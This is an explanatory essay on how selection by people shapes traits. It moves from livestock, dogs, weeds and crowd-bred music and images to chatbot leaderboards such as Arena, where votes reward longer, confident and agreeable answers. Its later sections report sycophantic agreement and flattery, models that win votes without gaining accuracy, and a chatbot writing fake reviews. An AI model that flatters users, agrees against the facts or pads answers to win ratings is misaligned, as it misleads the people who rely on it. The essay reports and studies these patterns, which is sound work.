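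Rauw and colleagues favour the explanation that an animal has limited energy and nutrients to divide among growth, reproduction, fighting disease and coping with stress. Selection for growth favours animals that put a larger share into growth, and traits outside the breeding goal are likely to lose resources first. Broilers suffered most because breeders selected them intensely, over short generations, and almost entirely for weight at a given age. Breeders of pigs and cattle selected less intensely and for more traits.

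The theory is less useful for predicting whether a particular behaviour will increase or decrease. A later review, *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, describes poultry that became less aggressive when selected for early body weight, and hens that became more aggressive when selected for egg production. Pigs selected for lean growth became more fearful. No one could have predicted these changes just from knowing that breeders wanted more meat or eggs.

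Most chatbot developers are more like cattle breeders than broiler breeders, because they check a candidate on mathematics, coding, chat and safety. A company that gives most weight to daily use is closer to a broiler breeder. The resource limit is looser for models, since a developer can add parameters or training. Still, a shortlist can create a trade-off even where training did not. If all the finalists have about the same total score, one that is unusually good at what voters notice must be worse at something else that counted towards the total. Voting then tends to favour finalists that are weaker on those other tests.

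### Hens that lay well alone

In the livestock cases, the high-yielding animals were themselves harmed. But hens can also harm their cage mates by pecking them, sometimes to death. Farmers commonly trim beaks to limit the damage.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried to solve the problem through selective breeding. Starting in 1982, he housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of this drop came by the third generation. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, partly because far more hens survived.

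The individually selected birds in Muir's comparison came from the same commercial line as his original hens but were sampled 20 years later, as Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) explain in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*. In the meantime, the company had selected the line for output in cages holding one hen each. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* retells a popular but inaccurate version, in which the individually selected birds were the most productive hens in a coop and turned out to be the bullies.

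Muir's group tested the newer commercial hens against the group-selected line and an unselected control. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but the group-selected hens laid the most in cages of twelve. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in the cages of twelve had died, against 54% of the control hens and 20% of the group-selected hens. The researchers left the beaks untrimmed and the lights bright, so mortality on a farm would be lower. Twenty years of commercial breeding may also have changed the line in other ways.

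The company's breeders scored each hen alone in a cage, so they cannot have been rewarding successful bullying. Aggression could increase without affecting a hen's score. The hens are therefore a better example of a hidden defect than of winning by hurting rivals.

A later experiment on quail more directly tests a case where animals do gain at each other's expense. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selected two lines for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method and 16 birds per cage for both. Cage mates shared a father in one line (the family cages) and all had different fathers in the other (the mixed cages). Over 17 short cycles of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and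 8.5% in the mixed cages.

The theory behind this result divides a bird's genetic effect into two parts. Let d be the effect of its genes on its own weight and s their effect on the weight of each cage mate. In a cage of n birds, the total effect is:

**d + (n − 1)s**

Suppose a bird's genes add 10 grams to its own weight but reduce the weight of each of its 15 cage mates by 1 gram. The net effect on the cage is 10 − 15 = −5 grams, so breeding from that bird makes the average cage lighter. A breeder choosing from a mixed cage picks the bird because it is heavier than its rivals. If the cage holds a single family, the harm falls on relatives that carry many of the same genes, which lowers the family's average weight. Plants can show the same contrast. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment on thale cress in which leaf area responded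 to selection among groups but not to selection among individuals.

Chatbot variants rarely affect each other while they are being compared. Two models that answer the same prompt on Arena do not influence each other's answers, and in an A/B test each works with its own users. Choosing between them is therefore more like selecting hens kept in single cages. Raters usually judge one model by its answer to one person, so they register something like d and miss s. A chatbot that readily writes fake product reviews may please the users who ask for them, but the shoppers who read those reviews do not rate the chatbot. A model that works well alone could also perform badly when many copies work together, if nobody tested it that way.

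### Small faults in dogs, and weeds that look like rice

Selection can also let faults build up that are unrelated to the trait people want. *Bottlenecks and selective sweeps during domestication have increased deleterious genetic variation in dogs* (Marsden, Ortega-Del Vecchyo et al., 2016) compared the genomes of 46 dogs from 34 breeds, 25 village dogs and 19 wolves. On average, dogs had a 2–3% higher burden of harmful mutations than wolves.

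They attribute most of this to bottlenecks, periods in which a population descends from only a few animals. Natural selection slowly removes slightly harmful mutations from a large population, but in a small one chance has more influence on which animals reproduce, so these mutations can spread by luck. As a rule of thumb, chance dominates when a mutation's effect on reproduction is smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the size of the breeding population. Selection can therefore act against a disadvantage of about 0.01% in a population of 5,000, but the disadvantage has to be about 1% in a population of 50.

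Marsden and colleagues found evidence against the common explanation that recent mating between close relatives caused the pattern. They simulated 300 years of strong inbreeding without the bottlenecks, and this did not reproduce the pattern in the real genomes. The pattern also remained when they excluded long stretches of DNA that showed signs of inbreeding.

There was also evidence of hitchhiking. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a breeder who selects for one gene also gets its neighbours. Regions with signs of strong selection contained more protein-changing mutations than expected, and more genes known to cause disease.

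An average increase of 2–3% is modest, but some breeds can fare much worse. *The genetic consequences of dog breed formation* reports that mutations associated with a heart-valve disease have become fixed in the cavalier King Charles spaniel, meaning the breed no longer has the alternative versions.

According to the same study, the strict breeding rules of the past 200 to 300 years closed each breed to outside dogs and let some disease mutations become common by chance.

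In small inbred populations, lethal mutations disappear quickly while slightly harmful ones become more common, according to *Deleterious alleles in the context of domestication, inbreeding, and selection*. The same probably applies to models. A variant that produces gibberish will not get through testing, but a fault that lowers a model's Arena score by five points could easily go unnoticed, because the scores of two identical copies differed by more than that.

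Selecting a single winner also creates the narrowest possible bottleneck, and all of its weights pass on together, as if every gene sat on one chromosome. Unlike dog breeders, developers can leave behind the faults in the winner's weights by restarting post-training from an earlier general model, though some faults may return through training data, including the winner's answers.

In the dog breeds, the faults spread because selection was too weak to remove them. When people actively search for a fault, they can make it harder to find, as rice farmers did by weeding. Barnyard grass grows among rice, and farmers have long pulled it out by hand. They removed the plants they could tell apart from rice, so the ones that looked most like rice survived to set seed. Over many generations, some of the weed came to resemble young rice, with similarly upright stems. Botanists call this Vavilovian mimicry,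 after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

This requires weeds that differ in how visible they are, an inspection that stays much the same, and survivors that reproduce. Developers partly meet these conditions when they discard variants that fail a set of tests and build on one that passes. They go through far fewer rounds than the rice farmers did, and they can change the tests between rounds, so choosing among finished variants gives a disguise little time to improve gradually. But even after one round, any faults left in the winner are ones the tests missed.

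## What happens when people pick the parents in computer evolution?

Selection experiments on animals take years, and few researchers can repeat one. On a computer, researchers can let thousands of people choose the parents, record every parent, and then rerun the process with parents chosen at random. They have used people's choices to breed pictures and music since the 1980s, a method called interactive evolutionary computation.

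### The loop and its limits

A program first makes a small population of designs at random. Each design has a list of instructions that serve as its genes. The program shows the designs to a person, who picks the ones they like. It then copies their genes with small random changes, often after mixing the genes of two parents, and shows the resulting designs as the next generation. This repeats until the person is satisfied or tired.

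*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on the method and traced it to the biologist Richard Dawkins. In 1986 Dawkins described biomorphs, branching figures whose genes set the number and angles of their branches. By repeatedly picking and mutating them, he bred several insect-like forms. In the early 1990s the artist Karl Sims bred pictures from mathematical equations that calculate the colour of each pixel, and let visitors to his exhibitions pick the parents. Others soon used the method to fit hearing aids and design products.

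The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can make one. In one test Takagi describes, it helped inexperienced people light a computer-generated scene but did not significantly help experienced designers.

When people pick the parents, each generation has to be small, because a screen can fit only a limited number of pictures and a listener can remember only a limited number of sounds. People also get tired, so a single user usually stops after 10 or 20 generations at most.

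People may also rate the same picture differently at different times. Takagi cites simulations, based on measurements of this inconsistency, in which it had little effect on the search. That is plausible for random errors, but a bias that most raters share would not cancel out.

Takagi also points out that if a person cannot tell two designs apart, the method must treat them as equally good, so it leads to a region of acceptable designs instead of a single best one.

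### DarwinTunes: music bred by its listeners

DarwinTunes was the first large-scale attempt to breed music by popular vote. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues ran it for 2,513 generations, with ratings from 6,931 people (*Evolution of music by public choice*, 2012). The population was 100 eight-second loops of sound. Listeners gave each loop one of five ratings, of which the worst was "I can't stand it" and the best was "I love it". The program took the loops in batches of 20 and mated the top ten, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012). The offspring combined their parents' code, with some random mutations, and the program then deleted the parents.

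Later, the researchers asked people to rate loops from different generations without telling them which generation each came from. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, so the remaining generations, roughly three-quarters of the total, added little. Clear chords and complex rhythms were associated with higher appeal, and both rose during the early generations and levelled off at about the same time as appeal.

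The loops could still have improved, because they had not reached the combination of the two features that MacCallum and colleagues estimated listeners would like best. The researchers used the Price equation to analyze the halt and attributed it mostly to transmission, because offspring had come to resemble their parents less closely. Listeners could still pick out the better loops, but much of what made those loops better was lost in the next generation.

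The loss has two likely causes. Mixing two parents can separate features that work well together, and a loop that already sounds good may be easier for a random mutation to spoil. A commentary by Chris Adami supports the first explanation, according to a summary by the BEACON Center, the evolution research centre he belongs to. The summary says that the two features were highly correlated and that mixing was probably breaking up good combinations of them.

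Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that the DarwinTunes experiment emphasises selection over other parts of cultural change. In DarwinTunes, the changes between generations are random, whereas people who pass on a song alter it to suit themselves. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that if songs grow simpler over generations of singers, this does not establish that anyone selected the simpler songs, because singers might simplify them while learning them.

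A smaller experiment included a control that helps with this problem. In *µTunes*, Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) asked visitors to a website which of two short melodies they preferred. About 7,000 comparisons produced 45 generations. They also ran a second population from the same starting melodies, in which a simulated coin toss decided each comparison.

Compared with the control, the melodies that people chose became simpler and more harmonious, while their rhythms became more varied. But rhythms also became more varied in the control, because of a flaw in how the program cut and joined melodies. Only the extra variety under real votes can reflect what listeners liked, and some of that could be luck, since there was only one run of each kind. For a chatbot, the equivalent control would be a series of versions in which a coin toss picked the winner each time. Without one, a steady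 increase in a trait could come from the engineers' methods rather than people's preferences.

### Picbreeder: a separate path for every user

DarwinTunes pooled everyone's ratings into one population. The Living Image Project did the same with pictures and waited for 300 votes before making each new generation. It collected 8,346 votes in 14 months and produced only 25 generations (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Voters also had no way to coordinate, so they struggled to steer the pictures towards anything recognisable.

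Users of Picbreeder, a website built by Secretan and colleagues, did not have to agree on which images to breed. Each user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, repeated this as often as they liked, and could then publish a result. Anyone else could branch from a published image by breeding new images from it, while the original stayed on the site.

Each image came from a small neural network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position. The breeding program, called NEAT, starts with simple networks and adds parts over the generations.

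The site opened in August 2007. In three years its users made more than 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 images, 88% of which branched from earlier ones. A published image took about 20 generations in its own session but had an average of 151 generations behind it, because each user could start where another had stopped. This got around the fatigue that Takagi described. Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, report almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

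Users tended to keep pictures that looked like recognizable things. The most common labels included "Face", "Eye", "Alien" and "Fish". When Secretan and colleagues bred networks for similar numbers of generations but chose the parents at random, the images had some structure but resembled nothing familiar.

Longer breeding did not make images more popular, however. The correlation between an image's total number of generations and its average rating was only 0.088. The number of parts in the network grew steadily with the generations (a correlation of about 0.95) because NEAT keeps adding parts. Complexity therefore grew greatly with little change in ratings, much as rhythms became more varied when coin tosses made the choices.

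Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all images. But most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, so a site that kept only its top-rated images would have lost much of its later success.

### Trying to breed the same images on purpose

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same breeding software could find Picbreeder images again when given them as targets. They chose six images and replaced the human user with a formula that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. They ran the software 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates in each generation instead of 15.

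| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs (original) | Average functions in the network (original) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) |
| Warp | 0 | none (5) | none (9) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (90) | none (25) |
| Skull | 0 | none (74) | none (23) |

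Woolley and Stanley explain that the steps towards a good image often look nothing like it. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept those images because they liked them, whereas a formula that scores resemblance to a skull would have rejected them. When the formula did succeed, the networks were larger than they needed to be, because it had rewarded small patches that each improved the match.

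The comparison probably makes Picbreeder look better than it was. Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them, and the skull's 74 generations leave out the branches that led elsewhere. They say that deliberately breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible. They argue that Picbreeder should be judged by how regularly it produces interesting images of any kind. It does well by that standard, but it is little help to someone who needs a particular result.

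The settings of the automated search may also matter. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the best networks had between 12 and 27 functions, whatever the target image was. The networks from the skull runs had 22 to 29 connections, while the original skull network had 57. So the networks were too large for the simple images and had too few connections for the skull. The scoring formula could have caused this, but so could the way the software added parts over thousands of generations.

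### Two skulls that look the same

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared the inside of the skull network with the inside of a network trained to draw the same skull. They rearranged the Picbreeder network into layers, gave a second network the same layout with random weights, and trained it with the standard method of many small adjustments. The two networks' pictures look identical.

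The activity of each artificial neuron in these networks can also be drawn as an image, which shows how each network builds up its skull. In the Picbreeder network, the left-right symmetry appears early, and different neurons represent features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the last layer, and the images from earlier layers are disorderly patchworks.

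The researchers then varied one weight at a time. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the picture. The researchers chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best and released the full set. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, because the network handles one regularity in several separate places and features that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

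This structure affects how well a network withstands further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on one part of an image, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and checked how much the rest of the image had deteriorated. It deteriorated substantially less in Picbreeder networks than in networks trained from scratch, as long as the variation suited the Picbreeder networks' structure, but a change that conflicted with that structure or was too large could still break it. Images from new networks trained to copy the orderly structure also deteriorated less, so the benefit does not depend on people having bred the network.

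For broilers and caged hens, selection on a visible result went with hidden harm. For the skull, repeated human choice went with better hidden structure, but this is weak evidence that the choice caused the structure. The Picbreeder network grew from a few parts, while the trained one had its full size from the start, and this alone might explain much of the difference in structure. Woolley and Stanley's experiment kept the growth and removed the human, but it also introduced a fixed target. They also mention novelty search, in which a program rewards behaviour it has not seen before. It produced simpler networks than a search with a fixed goal, even though no person chose anything. The lack of a target may therefore matter more than who does the choosing.

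Human choice could still have helped, because the hidden structure affected all the pictures in the next generation, even though Picbreeder users couldn't see it in a single picture. If small changes to a parent ruin the picture, most of its offspring are useless and the user has little reason to continue. A parent whose offspring vary in sensible ways, such as faces with wider or narrower mouths, gives the user something to choose. Users could therefore select for the structure without knowing that it existed. Lehman and Stanley offer much the same explanation.

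Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have disorderly structure, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In one example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the disorder may remain even when the answers are right. They also describe Picbreeder as a toy domain and do not claim that its method is better than ordinary training.

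### From pictures to chatbots

Some of these findings should apply to chatbots. As with the DarwinTunes loops, an improvement that raters notice may be lost when engineers build the next version. Combining everyone's votes to choose one variant is closer to the Living Image Project than to Picbreeder, where users with unusual tastes could continue evolving images on their own.

Picking the best of a few candidates can also mean picking the least bad. In an experiment in *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* (2025), 13 volunteers heard five versions of a recording in each of four rounds and voted for the one they liked most or disliked least. Only the winner went on to the next round. The versions differed because the researchers recorded the music in a noisy room, which introduced errors, and each of the five had more errors than the one before. Voting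 among such versions may only limit how much worse the recording gets.

People have also bred pictures with modern image generators. The genes are usually the generator's input numbers, so people's choices change the pictures but not the model. We can therefore learn little from these systems about what happens when people choose between versions of a model.

The largest difference from choosing between chatbots is how much of the output a person can examine. A Picbreeder image shows the network's output for every possible input, since each pixel is one input, and a listener hears the whole eight-second loop. Kumar and colleagues compare the full image to all the answers a language model could ever give, and by that comparison someone who votes on one chatbot answer has seen about one pixel of the skull image.

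Chatbot raters also don't see slightly altered copies of each model. Picbreeder users saw 15 altered copies of each image they picked, which gave them a clue about its inner structure. Two chatbot variants that gave the same answers would get the same votes, even if one would get much worse as soon as engineers trained it further.

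## Which traits win when people compare two answers?

People comparing two chatbot answers can see length and layout immediately, but they usually have to do some work to check whether the answers are true. Much of the evidence on which traits win comes from Arena, where visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026, by Arena's own count. Experiments with paid raters help explain those votes, because researchers can change an answer's tone or length and measure the effect on ratings.

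### How Arena turns votes into scores

A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so a ranking by win rate alone would be unfair. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a positive number, its strength π, and predicts that:

chance that A beats B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 1.5 and 1. A should beat B in 3 ÷ 4.5 = 67% of votes, and B should beat C in 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%. The formula also predicts that A would beat C 75% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. In practice, Arena starts with the votes and finds the strengths that fit them best.

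The published score is a logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. A's lead over B is therefore 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical models whose scores differed by 17 points, which corresponds to the higher-scoring one winning only 52% of votes.

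A single score also averages a model's results over whatever questions visitors happen to ask. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied by task, and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the research group that started Arena introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. For each vote, it measures how much longer A's answer is than B's:

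(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

It does the same for headers, lists and bold text, puts the four differences on a common scale, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = log π_A − log π_B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + …

The fitting procedure estimates each γ together with the models' strengths. Because each model has its own strength, a good model that always writes long answers doesn't by itself raise the estimate for length. That estimate comes mostly from how votes between the same two models vary with the relative length of their answers.

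In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the statistical model with added measures of tone and emoji use in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The last column below converts the 2024 estimates into win rates. Each shows how often an answer would beat one from an equally strong model if it were one standard deviation higher on that feature and the two answers were otherwise alike.

| Feature | Estimate, 2024 | Estimate, 2025 | Win rate (2024) |
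| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.5% |

Length matters far more than markup. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the estimates rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text, so much of the apparent appeal of formatting probably comes from the length of the answers that contain it. An advantage of six percentage points is modest in any one vote, but it can move a model many places in a crowded ranking. With length and markup controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

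LMSYS warns that these are only correlations. A longer answer may win because it shows its reasoning, in which case style control removes credit the model deserved. But length itself also seems to influence people's judgments. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanation and estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

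Tone has a smaller effect than it appears to from the raw votes. Chen and colleagues found that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Once they accounted for length, markup and which model wrote the answer, the estimated effects of tone were far smaller than that of length, and the estimated effect of emoji was close to zero. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them.

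Style control now seems to be the default for ordinary chat. Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* in August 2025 that the new search leaderboard would rank models by Bradley-Terry scores without style control, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two more biases, which it had found in votes collected partway through a chat. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

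These corrections change the leaderboard but not what people vote for. A developer that chooses between variants by uncorrected votes still selects for length.

### Fluency and correctness

Raters reward correct answers, but less than one might hope. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by models of that time. A separate group rated the same texts for overall quality. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

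Grammar and spelling mistakes had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, and people can't select for a trait that hardly varies. To get around this, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. So people probably prefer the more fluent answer when fluency varies, but it rarely varies among current models.

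Factual errors are also harder to spot. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. A refusal is easy to recognise, but checking a claim takes time and sometimes expertise. The people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions, so they had little besides the explanation to judge the answers by.

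Arena has since measured accuracy directly. In July 2026 it reported that it had extracted more than two million claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers and checked them with AI search agents. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true. The models that people preferred were slightly more accurate on average, but the correlation was weak.

Preference scores rose over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's stayed about the same over the past year. A company can therefore keep gaining votes without its models becoming more accurate, though these trends in released models don't show that votes held accuracy back.

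Part of the reason, Arena suggests, is that a long answer full of facts looks thorough and may win the vote, but each added claim is another chance to be wrong. People rarely prefer an answer that makes no claims, even though it cannot be wrong.

How much correctness helps an answer win depends on how often raters notice mistakes. Suppose a correct answer faces a longer one that contains a false claim. Raters who notice the claim always vote against it, and those who don't choose the longer answer 56% of the time, as in the table above. The correct answer then wins a majority only if at least 11% of raters notice the mistake. That many would easily notice an error in a sum that anyone can check, but they might not notice a false claim about an obscure legal rule. Arena found that models were least accurate on legal and government questions.

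Expert users may be better judges. In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that it considers expert-level, and reported that these prompts separate the models more sharply. That could be because people who ask expert questions notice more, or because the models differ more on hard questions. None of this evidence isolates the effect of giving raters more time.

Visitors to Arena's site can now choose a ranking that counts factual accuracy as well as votes. This ranking is off by default and gives accuracy a weight of 25%, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

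### Confidence

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' normal answers, although the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

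Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear which causes which, since people may also hear a better answer as more assertive. The researchers' own error counts weren't fully independent, because they had designed the experiment. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same rated quality, so raters did not always need assertiveness to rate a model highly.

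A later paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), tested hedges, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". When researchers added hedges to exactly those turns where an AI partner was wrong, people's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, and they saw the AI as much less confident. In another condition, the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on all correct turns, hedged or not, though neither drop was statistically significant. Badly aimed hedges may therefore reduce people's trust in a model without helping them much.

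Hedges can make a model less appealing even when they help users. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but also made users less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. A developer that selected models for users' confidence would therefore be selecting against hedges that helped users.

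People have some reason to prefer an answer without a hedge, though. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge when nobody asks them to, and found that hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But 75% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so a rater who judges by tone will do a little better than chance and miss most of the errors.

Developers can make tone more informative. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of an explanation to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It is unclear whether such a model would win more votes, because most of these experiments measured trust or acceptance. The closest measure to a vote comes from Hosking and colleagues, whose participants rated assertive answers higher in quality.

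### Picking the best of many variants

Arena's rules let developers test unreleased variants under anonymous names and see the scores privately. In April 2025 Singh and colleagues counted ten such variants from Google. They also found 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, in addition to the 27 already mentioned.

A company that publishes only its best score can find the variant that people really like most, and it also keeps any luck that raised that variant's score (the winner's curse). To estimate the combined gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score. Their paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text reports about 50 points from testing twenty.

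The discrepancy shows how much the gain depends on the spread of the variants' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, gaining 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 from twenty requires only about 27. Outsiders don't know the standard deviation for Meta's variants. In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

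The two sides largely measure different things. Arena's estimate covers luck, which new votes remove, while the simulation also includes real differences between variants, which new votes would confirm. Arena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of testing, which is reasonable for a leaderboard. But the next version can inherit a variant's real appeal, including any appeal that comes from long or confident answers.

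Singh and colleagues also tested two finalists for Cohere's model Aya-Vision-32B on the live site. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. A 38-point lead means winning about 55% of head-to-head votes. The margins of error overlap slightly, so some of the gap may be luck, but a developer choosing between these finalists would have had a strong reason to release the higher-scoring one.

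Votes can also shape a model through training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The models became much better at Arena's questions, but their scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

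Arena replied that this is weak evidence about its own leaderboard, because no human voted. The objection is fair. AI judges have biases of their own, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. Still, some gain on the live site is plausible, because 7.3% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

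### The Llama 4 that people voted for

In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one Meta had released. Meta's launch announcement mentioned only an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. Arena later said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

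Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Arena ranked the released version 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Luck can't explain much of that difference. The experimental version was still ninth, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* ranking by uncorrected votes, which uses data released in July 2025. People did prefer its answers, and style was part of the reason. Chen and colleagues found that it dropped in rank once they controlled for length, markup, tone and emoji.

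The case is weaker evidence about choosing between variants. Meta had trained this version to appeal to people, so its style may come more from that training than from any choice among the 27 variants. Meta also released a different model, so outside developers could not download and build on the one voters preferred.

### What Arena changed

Arena made several changes after these disputes. Since September 2025 it has marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release, which removes much of the luck. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers who launch a model on the site shortly before its general release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena takes the model off the leaderboard if the versions turn out to differ.

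Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Under the current policy, developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want, so they can still use votes to choose what to release.

Developers may soon need fewer voters to compare variants. In July 2026, Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* a ranking produced by reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences. With such scores, a developer could compare far more variants than visitors have time to judge, and would probably select for many of the visitors' tastes.

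## Do people prefer agreeable models, and does the preference last?

Length and confidence belong to an answer, whoever reads it. Agreeableness depends on the person asking, because the same answer can agree with one user and contradict another. The word also covers four different things. Suppose a user writes that they quit without notice because their boss deserved it. A chatbot could:

- agree with the opinion ("Your boss had it coming")
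- flatter the user ("Few people have that much courage")
- validate the feeling ("Anyone would be angry after that")
- use a warm tone ("What a week. Let's work out what you do next")

The last two replies are compatible with telling the user that leaving without notice was a mistake. The first isn't.

Models can show sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise in different amounts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that the two correspond to different patterns of activity inside models, and that strengthening or weakening one doesn't affect the other. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most excessive praise from models exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced. Raters could therefore like one kind of agreeableness and dislike another.

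### How often the agreeable answer wins

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed the chance that raters chose an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects, although truthfulness helped too.

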